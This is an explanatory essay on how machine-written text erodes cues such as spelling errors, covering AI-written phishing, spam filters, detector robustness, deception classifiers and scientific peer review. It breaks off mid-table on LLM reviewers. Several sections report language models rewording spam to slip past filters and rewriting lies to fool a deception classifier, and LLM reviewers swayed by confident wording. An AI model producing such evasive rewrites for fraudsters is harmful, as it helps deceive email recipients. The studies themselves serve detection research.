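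Because nobody can be certain who or what wrote a particular email, the team checked its methods on older emails. Almost no email from before ChatGPT's release can be machine-written, so nearly everything a detector flags in those emails is a false alarm. The 51% and 14% are conservative estimates from the most precise of three detectors. They may also be too low because the count includes only emails that Barracuda caught, and polished emails may be harder to catch. Models have become better and cheaper since April 2025, so the current shares are probably higher.

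Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human-written ones. Attackers also seemed to be testing different wordings of the same message to see which got past filters and drew more clicks. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so attackers who write English badly had the most to gain from AI. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, not to change their strategies.

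This supports Schaffer's account of the errors, at least for the senders who switched. It is much weaker evidence for or against Herley's argument, because a scammer can tell an absurd story in perfect English.

How much this weakens the cue depends on the share of frauds that machines write. Suppose that machine-written frauds contain no errors, and that errors still appear in 85% of human-written frauds and 5% of honest emails. If machines write 51% of frauds, errors appear in about 42% of all frauds, and the likelihood ratio of an error falls from 17 to about 8. A reader who relied on errors alone would then miss 58% of frauds, up from 15%. If machines write 14%, as in business email compromise, the ratio falls only to about 15. These figures are rough because the 85% comes from university phishing and the 51% from spam in general.

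The FBI's public warning *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (December 2024) states that AI tools can correct errors that might otherwise serve as warning signs, and that foreign criminals use them for translation when they target Americans. Its list of tips leaves out spelling and grammar but includes looking for distorted hands and unrealistic teeth in images. Those are also surface cues, and better image generators will remove them too. The more durable tips are to agree on a secret word with one's family and to hang up and call the organisation back.

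### Does better wording bring more clicks?

Fraudsters evidently think polished writing helps them, but that doesn't prove it does. The cleanest test would send people the same message with and without errors, but the best-known experiments with language models compare other things.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies to use personalised emails. The researchers sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 employees of a German university. Some employees got a generic email and others got spear phishing, a fraudulent message tailored to one recipient. People wrote some of the emails of each kind, and language models wrote the others.

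| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, machine-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Personalised, machine-written | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised, human-written | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The 10.0% is the share of emails sent. As a share of emails delivered, like the other rates, it would be 10.4%.)

The two generic emails did about equally well, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The machine-written email invited staff to a survey about internal communication, while the human-written one asked them to reset a password. If one of these stories was more enticing, it could have hidden a difference due to the writing. The researchers also did not vary the number of language errors. They adapted the human-written email from the university's own awareness training, so it does not represent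 the misspelled emails in the phish bowls well. At most, the comparison suggests that a generic email written by a machine has no large advantage over a competent human template.

Personalisation seems to matter more, though not as much as the table implies. Czybik and colleagues could personalise emails only for staff about whom they found public information. Most of the generic emails went to staff about whom they found none, and the two groups may differ in other ways. But the team also sent generic emails to about 600 staff with public information, divided into three subgroups by how much there was. Across these subgroups, the click rate was 5.6% to 7.6% for the machine-written generic email, 3.3% to 6.1% for the human-written one, and 6.3% to 12.7% for the personalised machine-written emails. Among comparable people, personalising the email therefore raised clicks by a factor of about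 1.5 to 2, less than the near-tripling the paper reports for the whole sample. It made hardly any difference for the staff with the most public information.

The human-written personalised emails did best. A senior researcher spent seven minutes on each, using the same information that the models had. Only 99 were delivered, so the true click rate could plausibly be from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the models' 10%. The models also wrote fluently, so fluency probably doesn't explain the difference. It seems likelier that the researcher had a better sense of what would interest each recipient, and current models may have caught up on that.

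All of these rates come from people who were on their guard, because the university had told staff a week earlier to expect simulated phishing and to delete anything suspicious. Two of its campaigns in 2024 had drawn clicks from 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients. Some people who click would stop before typing a password.

The biggest change is the price. Each machine-personalised email cost about three cents, while an expert needed seven minutes to produce one. A message that mentioned the recipient's work used to show that somebody had taken trouble over it, so it was unlikely to be a bulk fraud. That inference is becoming less reliable for the same reason that tailored proposals lost their value on Freelancer.com.

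### Why "54% against 12%" is not a result about language

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports more striking figures. The study randomly assigned 101 participants to four groups. Of those who got fully machine-written phishing emails, 54% clicked, compared with 12% in the control group. This comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of AI on phishing, or of good prose.

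The other two groups show why that is wrong. Emails by human experts also reached 54%, and machine-written emails that people had checked and could improve reached 56%. The researchers adapted the control group's generic message from spam in their own inboxes and softened its wording until email programs stopped blocking it, so it was not the crudest kind of spam. The other three groups got emails that matched their field or recent work and used established persuasion techniques. The control email therefore differed from the rest in story, relevance and persuasive technique as well as wording, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. It does show that machine-written emails can work about as well as those by experts.

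Each group had about 25 people, so the 12% represents three clicks, and the true rate behind the 54% could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The participants had signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, which may be why they clicked so much more often than the German university staff. Microsoft has published the same two figures, but they very probably come from this experiment and so wouldn't independently confirm it.

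Machine-written phishing emails were less effective in an earlier experiment led by Heiding, with 112 participants. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), 19–28% of people clicked on generic phishing emails, 30–44% on emails by GPT-4 and 69–79% on emails that people had designed using expert rules. The machine-written emails were presumably fluent in both experiments, so if the later improvement is real, and not just a result of small and different samples, it probably came from better targeting and persuasion.

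### What people look for now

Readers still pay attention to wording, but look for different things in it. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed simulated phishing emails to 180 American workers. A language model had written the emails using details of the workers' jobs. Participants rated how convincing each email was and explained their ratings of the most and least convincing ones. The table shows what they mentioned in the 701 usable explanations.

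| What participants mentioned | Share of explanations | Share of mentions that counted against the email |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with their own work | 46% | 33% |
| Tone, clarity and formatting | 46% | 53% |
| What the email asked them to do | 23% | 76% |
| Who the sender was | 21% | 58% |
| A benefit, favour or reward | 14% | 24% |
| Urgency or pressure | 12% | 48% |
| Whether email was the usual channel | 9% | 94% |

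When participants complained about style, they now objected more to emails that were too friendly, too flattering or full of boilerplate than to mistakes. One took stock phrases such as "I hope this finds you well" as a sign of a scam. These cues may not be very useful, because honest people write that way too, especially now that many of them use the same models. Other participants praised an email for being casual or professional, depending on how people write in their own office.

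Urgency is one of the most familiar warning signs in security training, but participants took it as a sign that an email was genuine about as often as a sign that it was fraudulent. Some thought a 48-hour deadline meant the matter was real.

An unexpected channel aroused suspicion most consistently. Participants wrote that a colleague would have shared the document in Microsoft Teams, or that the company would have phoned. Participants also spotted emails by wrong details about their jobs, as when one email asked a person who never writes lesson plans to bring some. To use these cues, a reader has to compare the message with what only an insider is likely to know. A fraudster can't fix such mistakes with better prose, although better information about the target would help.

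More personal detail made the emails more persuasive on the whole. Participants said they would open the link in 32% of responses when the email mentioned only their workplace, and in 43% when it also drew on their job, a coworker and a shared project. Among the other responses, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28%, and more people said they would just delete it. If people behave this way at work, security teams and phish bowls will receive too few reports of the best-targeted attacks.

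Francia and colleagues measured which cues participants relied on. Every email in the study was simulated phishing, and the participants knew this, so their explanations can't show which cues distinguish fraudulent emails from genuine ones.

In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) built 146 emails for a fictitious energy company. Of these, 69 were phishing and 77 were legitimate, and most came in pairs with the same subject and a similar tone. Thirty participants first took a short training course on nine warning signs, including grammatical errors. The emails contained few such errors because the researchers wanted realistic workplace phishing. Participants still recognised 74.7% of the phishing emails and 88.8% of the legitimate ones.

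A verdict of "phishing" from these participants therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 6.7, compared with roughly 1.2 for a verdict of "lie" from ordinary observers in lie-detection studies. So people can detect phishing fairly well without language errors when an email has other warning signs. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers had built those signs into the emails, and the participants had just studied those signs and had no other work to do.

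The remaining cues also make people distrust honest senders. Winokur and colleagues counted six features in each email: links, attachments, generic greetings, urgent language, outside senders and requests for personal information. Each additional feature raised the odds that participants would recognise a phishing email by about 46%, but lowered the odds that they would recognise a legitimate one by about 32%. A real finance department can't easily avoid sending urgent requests with links and attachments, so these emails look suspicious.

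Phishing is also much rarer in a real inbox than in the experiment. If one email in a hundred were phishing and people judged as accurately as these participants did, only about 6% of the emails they flagged would be fraudulent. As with the misspelled bank email, even that chance of fraud justifies a phone call.

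## What happens to automatic filters that learned the old cues?

Most email passes through an automatic filter before anyone reads it, and many filters learned to recognise fraud by its wording. Fluent text that takes little effort to produce therefore affects software as well as people. An employer who notices that tailored letters have lost their value can start ignoring them, but a filter keeps its old weights until someone retrains it.

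### How a filter turns words into a score

Spammers changed their spelling to get past software long before language models existed. According to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), they responded to early filters with spellings such as "V1agra" and "FREEE". So some spammers misspelled words on purpose to fool software rather than to select gullible readers.

In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, in *A Plan for Spam*, proposed a filter that learns from examples. The user collects a few thousand spam emails and a few thousand legitimate ones, and the program counts how often each word appears in each pile. From these counts it estimates, for every word, the probability that an email containing it is spam. In Graham's mail, this was 97% for "sex" and 99% for "sexy". When a new email arrives, the program combines the probabilities of its words using Bayes' rule. With no other evidence,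 an email containing both words scores

$$\frac{0.97 \times 0.99}{0.97 \times 0.99 + 0.03 \times 0.01} \approx 99.97\%$$

This amounts to multiplying likelihood ratios, as with the misspelled bank email, but starting from even odds. A probability of 97% corresponds to a ratio of about 32, and 99% to 99. As with the words in the Prosper loan requests, multiplying the ratios overstates the certainty, but an email is still sorted correctly if its score falls on the right side of the threshold.

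Words that are rare in spam, such as "though", "tonight" and "apparently", lower an email's spam score. A word's position can matter too. In Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), "free" has a spam probability of 98% in a subject line but only 65% in the body. Suppose a friend's email has "free" in the subject line and, in the body, three words that each have a spam probability of 10% (an invented figure). The three words cut the odds of spam from 49:1 to 49:729, a probability of about 6%, so the email gets through.

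Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam emails in 1,000. Misspelling words to evade it would backfire, because legitimate senders hardly ever write "V1agra". He argued that spammers could get around any other barrier, but that "they have to deliver their message, whatever it is". But his filter recognises the words in a message, and a language model can reword the message.

Phishing researchers used language errors as evidence in much the same way. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier detector that looked for grammatical errors, wrong syntax and inconsistent usage. The detector classified each email by its similarity to known examples and reached 97% accuracy. Another team compared the subjects and objects of verbs, but this helped only with certain verbs.

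### When senders change how they write

A classifier gives weight to whatever separated fraudulent from legitimate emails in its training data, even if the connection is incidental. It then makes mistakes when the emails it classifies differ from those it was trained on, a problem known as distribution shift.

Suppose again that language errors appear in 85% of fraudulent emails and 5% of honest ones. A filter trained on these emails learns to divide the odds of fraud by about 6 when an email has no errors. If fraudsters then make errors in just 10% of their emails, the filter should divide the odds by only 1.06. For an error-free email that is otherwise as likely to be fraudulent as not, the outdated filter calculates a 14% chance of fraud, but the correct figure is 49%. Retraining would fix this, but someone has to collect and label recent frauds first.

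Apache SpamAssassin's *Bayes Introduction* warns users not to train this widely used open-source filter on other people's mail or on public spam collections, because it would learn misleading associations. Researchers often have to use public collections anyway, since private email is hard to obtain.

Kulal and colleagues tried to make their detector less dependent on spelling by correcting mistakes before classifying each email. The detector reached 94.26% accuracy on emails from later years than its training data. But 83% of the test emails were legitimate, so a program that approved everything would have scored 83%. The legitimate emails came from one company, Enron, in 2001 and 2002, while the phishing emails dated from 2015 to 2024. The detector could have done well partly by recognising Enron's business or the period in which an email was written.

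Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword spam that the SpamAssassin filter had caught. Up to 73.7% of the reworded emails got through when they lacked most of their headers, the technical lines that accompany a message. With the headers in place, 9.4% got through (107 of 1,135).

Most of the drop in detection came from removing the headers. Before any rewording, SpamAssassin caught 1,457 of 2,361 spam emails with full headers but only 189 of 2,091 without them. The 73.7% (101 of 137) therefore applies only to the few emails the filter could still catch without headers, many of which it may have caught only narrowly.

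The test is also weak evidence about Bayesian filtering, despite the paper's title. SpamAssassin's Bayesian classifier stays inactive until it has learned from at least 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails, according to the Apache documentation. Josten and Weis used the default configuration and report no such training, so they may have tested only SpamAssassin's other rules. The spam was also almost 20 years old, and the language model they used is now obsolete.

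### Ten detectors on machine-written phishing

For the 2026 revision of their 2025 survey, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Chen, Wu and colleagues ran five academic and five industrial phishing detectors without retraining them. They scored each detector by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The table shows five of the ten.

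| Detector | Score on human-written text | Score on machine-written text |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet (academic) | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| ScamLLM (academic) | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| SpamAssassin (industrial) | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Email Agent (industrial) | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| PiMRef (academic) | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Nine of the ten filters did worse on machine-written text, though PiMRef's drop was tiny. Several were poor on human-written text too, so machine writing can't be their only problem. Chen and colleagues caution that the two datasets differ in other ways, which could explain part of the decline.

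Two narrower comparisons show that wording does matter. The detectors' results differed significantly between three reworded versions of the same 1,600 phishing messages. Every detector's results also changed when only the language model that wrote the phishing changed. SecureNet caught just 7.4% of the phishing written by DeepSeek, while a detector called XGBoost caught 87.8%. But both had the same overall score on that set (0.20), so XGBoost must have raised many false alarms.

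The survey also contains an example of pooling. Chen and colleagues measured combinations of persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority and attempts to be likeable. In human-written text, every combination they report was stronger in phishing than in legitimate messages. In machine-written text, only two were, and only very slightly, while twelve were slightly stronger in legitimate messages. Machine-written phishing was more persuasive than human-written phishing, but for most combinations the increase was even larger in legitimate messages.

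Explicit requests remained more useful to detectors than style. Phishing that SecureNet caught but the best industrial detector missed had fewer signs of urgency and fewer requests to log in or submit information than phishing that both caught. The two groups were almost equally conversational. These associations don't prove that the industrial detector missed messages because they had fewer requests.

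### Making lies look true and truths look false

Software that looks for lies in written statements faces a similar problem. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) cite a meta-analysis in which such classifiers averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 54% for unaided people. They tested how easily people and a language model, Llama 3.3, could mislead such a classifier.

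The classifier had learned from short accounts of memorable events, some real and others invented from a summary of someone else's experience. It was right 78% of the time. People and the model rewrote accounts to reverse the classifier's verdict while trying to preserve the meaning, with up to ten attempts and feedback after each.

The researchers also measured how the rewriting changed several cues. One was a score that subtracts words about thinking from perceptual detail, such as what the writer saw or heard. According to one theory of deception, true accounts should score higher.

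| | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truths that passed as lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Change in the detail score when making a lie look true | +0.81 | +2.26 |
| Change in the detail score when making a truth look false | −2.96 | +2.57 |

People raised the score to make lies look true and lowered it to make truths look false. This fits Hartwig and Bond's conclusion that people's intuitions about lying are roughly right. The language model raised the score in both cases, so it was very good at making lies look true but almost useless at making truths look false.

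Even ordinary paraphrasing had some of this effect. When the researchers asked the model to reword statements without mentioning deception, the classifier labelled 35.4% of the lies as true but only 0.8% of the truths as lies. Asking a chatbot just to tidy up a false statement may therefore make it look more truthful to such a classifier.

The 90.6% probably overstates the danger somewhat. Pfründer and colleagues used only statements that the classifier judged correctly with at least 80% confidence, so some of the later drop in confidence may be regression to the mean. They also attacked only one classifier. Llama 3.3 is an older model, but Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 were also better at disguising lies than at making truths look false.

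Even when nobody was trying to mislead the classifier, a change of subject matter brought its accuracy close to chance. Its accuracy was 51–59% on four other collections of true and false statements, including court transcripts.

### Fake-news detectors that learned style

A detector that seems to recognise fake news may have mostly learned to recognise sensational writing. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) tested 13 detectors on three collections of articles, using GPT-3.5 to rewrite real news in a tabloid style and fake news in a mainstream style. Some detectors' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed fakes and false alarms, fell by as much as 38 points.

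As a remedy, the team built a detector called SheepDog. A language model rewrites each training article in a sober style and a sensational one. Training penalises the detector for judging the original and the two rewrites differently, so that it learns to disregard style. The detector also learns from a language model's reasons for considering an article fake, such as a lack of credible sources.

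The table compares SheepDog with RoBERTa, the language model it is built on, after ordinary training.

| Collection | RoBERTa, original articles | RoBERTa, restyled articles | SheepDog, original articles | SheepDog, restyled articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (politics) | 87.4 | 76.2 | 88.4 | 81.0 |
| GossipCop (celebrities) | 74.1 | 71.0 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| LUN (satire, hoaxes and propaganda against reliable news) | 82.1 | 52.5 | 93.0 | 85.6 |

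SheepDog improves dramatically only on LUN, where satire, hoaxes and propaganda each have a distinctive style that an ordinary detector can learn to rely on heavily. Nearly all of the gain comes from the restyled training articles. Without them, SheepDog scores just 53.3 on the restyled LUN articles.

Disregarding style did not make SheepDog worse on the original articles, so style seems to have added little to what the detector could get from the content. However, Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to restyle both the training and the test articles, so SheepDog may do less well on text from other models.

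The 38-point drop came from Llama 2, a general language model that the team asked for a verdict without training it for the task. So replacing a trained detector with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the reliance on style.

### Asking whether an email is suspicious

Language models may be better at detecting phishing than fake news. Whether an article is true depends on facts outside the text, but a phishing email has to ask the recipient to do something, and a model can judge whether that request makes sense.

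Heiding and colleagues had models rate how likely each of 381 emails was to be suspicious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and raised no false alarms. It caught all 301 machine-written phishing emails and all nine by human experts, so polished writing did not seem to hinder it. The ten it missed were among 53 everyday phishing emails, of which it caught 81%. Some of these may have been in its training data, so even 81% may be too high.

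In the team's earlier trial with 20 emails, in the third quarter of 2024, models did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked only about its intention. But the question alone was not enough, as GPT-4o caught only 2–50% of the machine-written phishing in the larger test, depending on the source, and wrongly flagged two legitimate emails. Both models are now old, so these figures are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

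The result is also less reliable than it looks. The researchers' own tool generated 250 of the phishing emails from a single prompt template, for imaginary recipients, so these emails were probably quite similar. The models could also see the sender's address, and Claude often cited it as a reason for suspicion, so its success doesn't show how well it would judge the text alone.

The most serious limitation is that only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate. Even if Claude wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails, it would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms among 18. In an inbox where one email in a hundred is phishing, most of the emails it flagged at that rate would be legitimate. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, about 91% of them would be phishing.

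## Does polished scientific prose still indicate sound research?

Journals and conferences receive more papers than anyone can check closely, so editors and reviewers have long paid attention to the writing as well as the research. Odd phrasing made them suspicious, and they took sophisticated prose as a sign of competence.

### Tortured phrases

In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov drew attention to "tortured phrases", strange substitutes for established technical terms. Papers used "counterfeit consciousness" to mean artificial intelligence and "colossal information" to mean big data. The likely source was software that rewrites text by swapping in synonyms. Plagiarism checkers look for matching strings of words, so this software lets people copy a passage without being detected. Many of the phrases came from articles in one reputable journal that had passed peer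 review.

Tortured phrases are an unusually good cue. Anyone who has read a few papers on artificial intelligence, even in a second language, knows what the field is called, so hardly any honest paper contains such a phrase. This gives the cue a very high likelihood ratio and makes it fairer to second-language writers than spelling mistakes are. It doesn't prove that the results are fabricated, though, because some researchers may have used rewritten text only to pad out a real study.

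Language models remove the cue because they can reword a passage without changing its technical terms. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in several styles, with instructions to keep those terms. Every style of rewrite scored above 0.99 out of 1 on a measure of vocabulary shared with the originals. The rewrites left more than half of the sentences unchanged, so a plagiarism checker would still match them. But a model that reworded every sentence could presumably keep the terms too.

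A tortured phrase is still strong evidence against the paper that contains it, and searching for such phrases still turns up bad papers from earlier years. But their absence from a new paper is no longer reassuring.

### Complex prose and success in peer review

Good prose may have indicated good research, as tailored proposals indicated good freelancers, because it took effort and a grasp of the subject. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it still does. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). They also used 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, and about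 28,000 reviews, which ICLR publishes even for rejected papers.

Nobody had recorded which authors used a language model, so the team inferred it from the abstracts. They counted how often each word appeared in abstracts from before ChatGPT and in GPT-3.5's rewrites of those abstracts. Let $P$ be the probability of a sentence's wording if a person wrote it, and $Q$ its probability if the model did. If a share $\alpha$ of an abstract's sentences come from the model, the probability of a sentence is

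$$(1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q$$

For each abstract, the team found the $\alpha$ that made its wording most probable. They classed a paper dating from after ChatGPT's release as assisted if its $\alpha$ was above 0.1, or above 0.15 for ICLR papers.

To measure complexity, they reversed the sign of the Flesch Reading Ease score, a standard formula based on the length of sentences and words:

$$\text{complexity} = 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 206.835$$

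An abstract with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about −12. Adding one syllable to every tenth word raises the score by 8.5 points, as much as making each sentence 8 words longer.

The team used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for the quality of preprints posted since 2023. For the ICLR submissions, they used the reviewers' scores.

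Assisted papers had more complex prose on average. Among unassisted papers, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published and got higher review scores. Among assisted papers, those with more complex prose were less successful, both in all three repositories and at ICLR. The team found the same reversal for syllables per word, clauses built on "-ing" verbs and promotional words, but a much weaker one for sentence length, so the pattern seems to come mainly from vocabulary.

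The reversal is statistically clear, but the effects are small. A 20-point difference in complexity is about 24 syllables per hundred words. According to the paper's regressions, when two arXiv or bioRxiv preprints from the same field and month differ by that much, the more complex one has roughly 4% higher odds of publication if both are unassisted and roughly 4% lower odds if both are assisted. Starting from an even chance, its probability of publication would be 51% in the first case and 49% in the second. On SSRN, the odds are about 13% higher if both are unassisted and 6% lower if both are assisted. ICLR reviewers, scoring out of 10, gave the more complex paper about 0.1 points more if both were unassisted and 0.06 points less if both were assisted.

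So complexity was a very weak cue even among unassisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues write that complex machine-written language "often disguises weak scientific contributions", which is a strong conclusion for such small effects. Their complexity score also doesn't measure polish directly, since a clumsy sentence full of long words scores high.

### How a correlation can change sign

The reversal can happen even if the tool makes no paper worse. In an invented example, 60% of sound papers and 40% of weak ones have complex prose when researchers write without help. Researchers writing another 100 sound papers and 100 weak ones then use a language model. Some have it rewrite everything, which always produces complex prose, and the rest use it so lightly that their style doesn't change. If 20 of the sound papers and 80 of the weak ones get the full rewrite, the counts are as follows.

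| | Sound papers | Weak papers | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, complex prose | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Unassisted, plain prose | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Assisted, complex prose | 68 | 88 | 44% |
| Assisted, plain prose | 32 | 12 | 73% |

Complex prose suggests sound research in the unassisted papers but weak research in the assisted ones, where it mostly shows how heavily the writers relied on the tool. An editor who can't tell which papers were assisted learns nothing from it, because across all 400 papers it appears in 128 sound ones and 128 weak ones, a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

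The studies offer some support for this but can't confirm that it happened. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,957 submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* from January 2021 to February 2026. It scored each abstract from 0 to 100% with Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text. The table covers submissions since ChatGPT's release. A desk rejection means that editors rejected the paper without sending it to reviewers. Readability is in standard deviations, with higher numbers for easier text.

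| Machine-writing score | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise | Average readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 0.04 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | −0.33 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | −0.61 |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | −1.27 |

Heavily machine-written papers did much worse, but light use made no visible difference. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the score no longer had a statistically significant link with editors' decisions. This suggests that authors whose papers fare badly anyway use the tools more. It fits less well with authors using the tools mainly on their own weakest papers, since that should produce a link among papers by the same author. However, few authors submit several papers to one journal, so the comparison may be too imprecise to detect a link.

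### How far to trust the reversal

*Organization Science*'s records support only half of the reversal. Among the papers scoring over 70%, those that survived the editors' screening were easier to read than the group as a whole (−1.09 against −1.27), so complex prose was a bad sign, as in the preprints. But surviving papers were also slightly easier to read in the 0–15% group (0.10 against 0.04), the opposite of what the preprint study would predict. The difference is tiny, and management editors may just like plain prose more than physicists do. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that complexity was ever a good sign across all of science.

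Kusumegi and colleagues write in their own version of the paper that they "do not provide causal identification". Authors chose whether to use a language model, and those who did may differ from the rest in experience or research quality. Controlling for field and month considerably weakened the reversal on arXiv, which suggests that part of the raw pattern came from differences in field and posting date.

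The detector could also have contributed to the result. The team ran it only on abstracts and acknowledges that it almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit machine-written text. If careful authors edit more, as seems likely, some of the best assisted papers were classified as unassisted, which would make assisted papers look weaker than they were. Random detection errors would instead make the two groups look more alike.

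The publication window is also short. A preprint from January 2023 had about 18 months to get published, while one from May 2024 had only weeks. Peer review in many fields takes longer than that, so "unpublished" often meant "still under review". The ICLR scores show the same reversal without this problem, so they are some of the best evidence in the study. But publication and review scores both measure reviewers' opinions, and reviewers can be wrong about whether research is sound.

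The models dated from 2023 and early 2024, and the study would now be hard to repeat with the same kind of detector. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language models rewrite scientific abstracts and trained detectors on the results. A detector trained on GPT-4's rewrites, set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts, caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onwards. A detector based on GPT-3.5 would probably miss many of today's AI-assisted papers.

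There may soon be too few unassisted papers to compare with assisted ones, judging by the title of another paper, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026). As assistance becomes normal, it should also become weaker evidence about the authors. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, already concludes that assisted writing is "not simply a marker of lower-quality" scholarship. But those articles had all been published, so the analysis probably missed the weakest assisted papers.

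Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers should mostly disregard competent prose because it is now available to everyone. This somewhat overstates its availability, since the heavily machine-written abstracts at *Organization Science* were much harder to read than the others. But reviewers who followed the advice would probably lose little information about the quality of the research. At that journal, an abstract that was one standard deviation easier to read had only a 2–3 percentage point lower chance of desk rejection.

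### Who gains, and what editors may use instead

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that authors posted more preprints after they started using language models, by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN compared with non-users. The increase was largest for authors who probably face a language barrier. On bioRxiv, it was 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40% for authors with white-sounding names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

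This part of the study has drawn the most criticism. The team dated each author's adoption from the first month in which the detector flagged one of their papers. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) point out in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that an author who posts three papers in a month gives the detector three chances to flag one. The month before the first flag has no flagged paper, so it tends to be a slow month, and later months look more productive by comparison even if the author's usual output never changed. When Renault and colleagues instead flagged papers containing the word "data", "paper" or "find", output seemed to rise just as much.

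Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the problem in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, but argue that it is too small to explain the whole increase. They identified language model users from papers posted in 2023 and compared their output in the first halves of 2022 and 2024, which avoids the slow month. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was, but this comparison has no control group. A more conservative design with one gives an increase of about 7%. Language model users probably did become more productive, but by less than the original figures suggest.

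The critics' formula also casts some doubt on the gap between language groups. If the detector flags a share $p$ of papers, the false increase is $1/(1-p) - 1$ in their simplest case. This is 11% if it flags one paper in ten and 43% if it flags three in ten. Authors who face a language barrier probably use the tools more and get flagged more often, so some of their larger gain could be an artefact. They plausibly still gain the most, because writing in English takes them the most effort.

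Posting more papers also doesn't necessarily mean getting more of them accepted. At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries had a desk rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams', after controlling for readability and machine writing. Using AI did not narrow that gap.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that as writing becomes less informative, editors may rely more on who the authors are and where they work, though their study has no data on whether editors are doing this. Employers on Freelancer.com similarly gave more weight to reputation. If editors do the same, researchers whose English no longer holds them back may instead be at a disadvantage because their university is little known.

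### LLM reviewers and confident wording

Another response is to have language models help assess papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used their rewritten papers to test whether style sways the models, which is a separate question from whether the models can check methods and data.

The 504 papers were ICLR 2026 submissions, 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of 21 subject areas. Claude Opus 5 produced four main versions of each. The "native" version used a wider vocabulary and more varied set phrases than the "non-native" one, but both had to be grammatical and fit to publish. The confident version had fewer hedges (words such as "may" and "suggests") and more boosters (words such as "clearly"), while the hesitant version had the opposite. The model was told not to change any claims, results, numbers or citations, and it rewrote each section separately so that it couldn't bring in material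 from elsewhere in the paper.

In automated checks, the versions stayed very close to the originals in meaning and technical vocabulary. The hesitant versions scored lowest on a test of factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones. Deleting the hedges and boosters raised the hesitant versions' score only to 0.935.

The content may therefore have differed slightly between versions. In the confident version of a sample passage from the researchers' own paper, papers with different styles "invariably differ" in content and quality, while in the hesitant version they "tend also to differ". A reviewer could reasonably judge these two claims differently.

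Six language models then reviewed each version separately and gave it a score out of 10. The table shows how often one version of a paper scored higher than the other. The remaining pairs were ties.

| LLM reviewer | Confident version higher | Hesitant version higher | Native version higher | Non-native version higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 17% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
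| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 33% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 24% | 19% |
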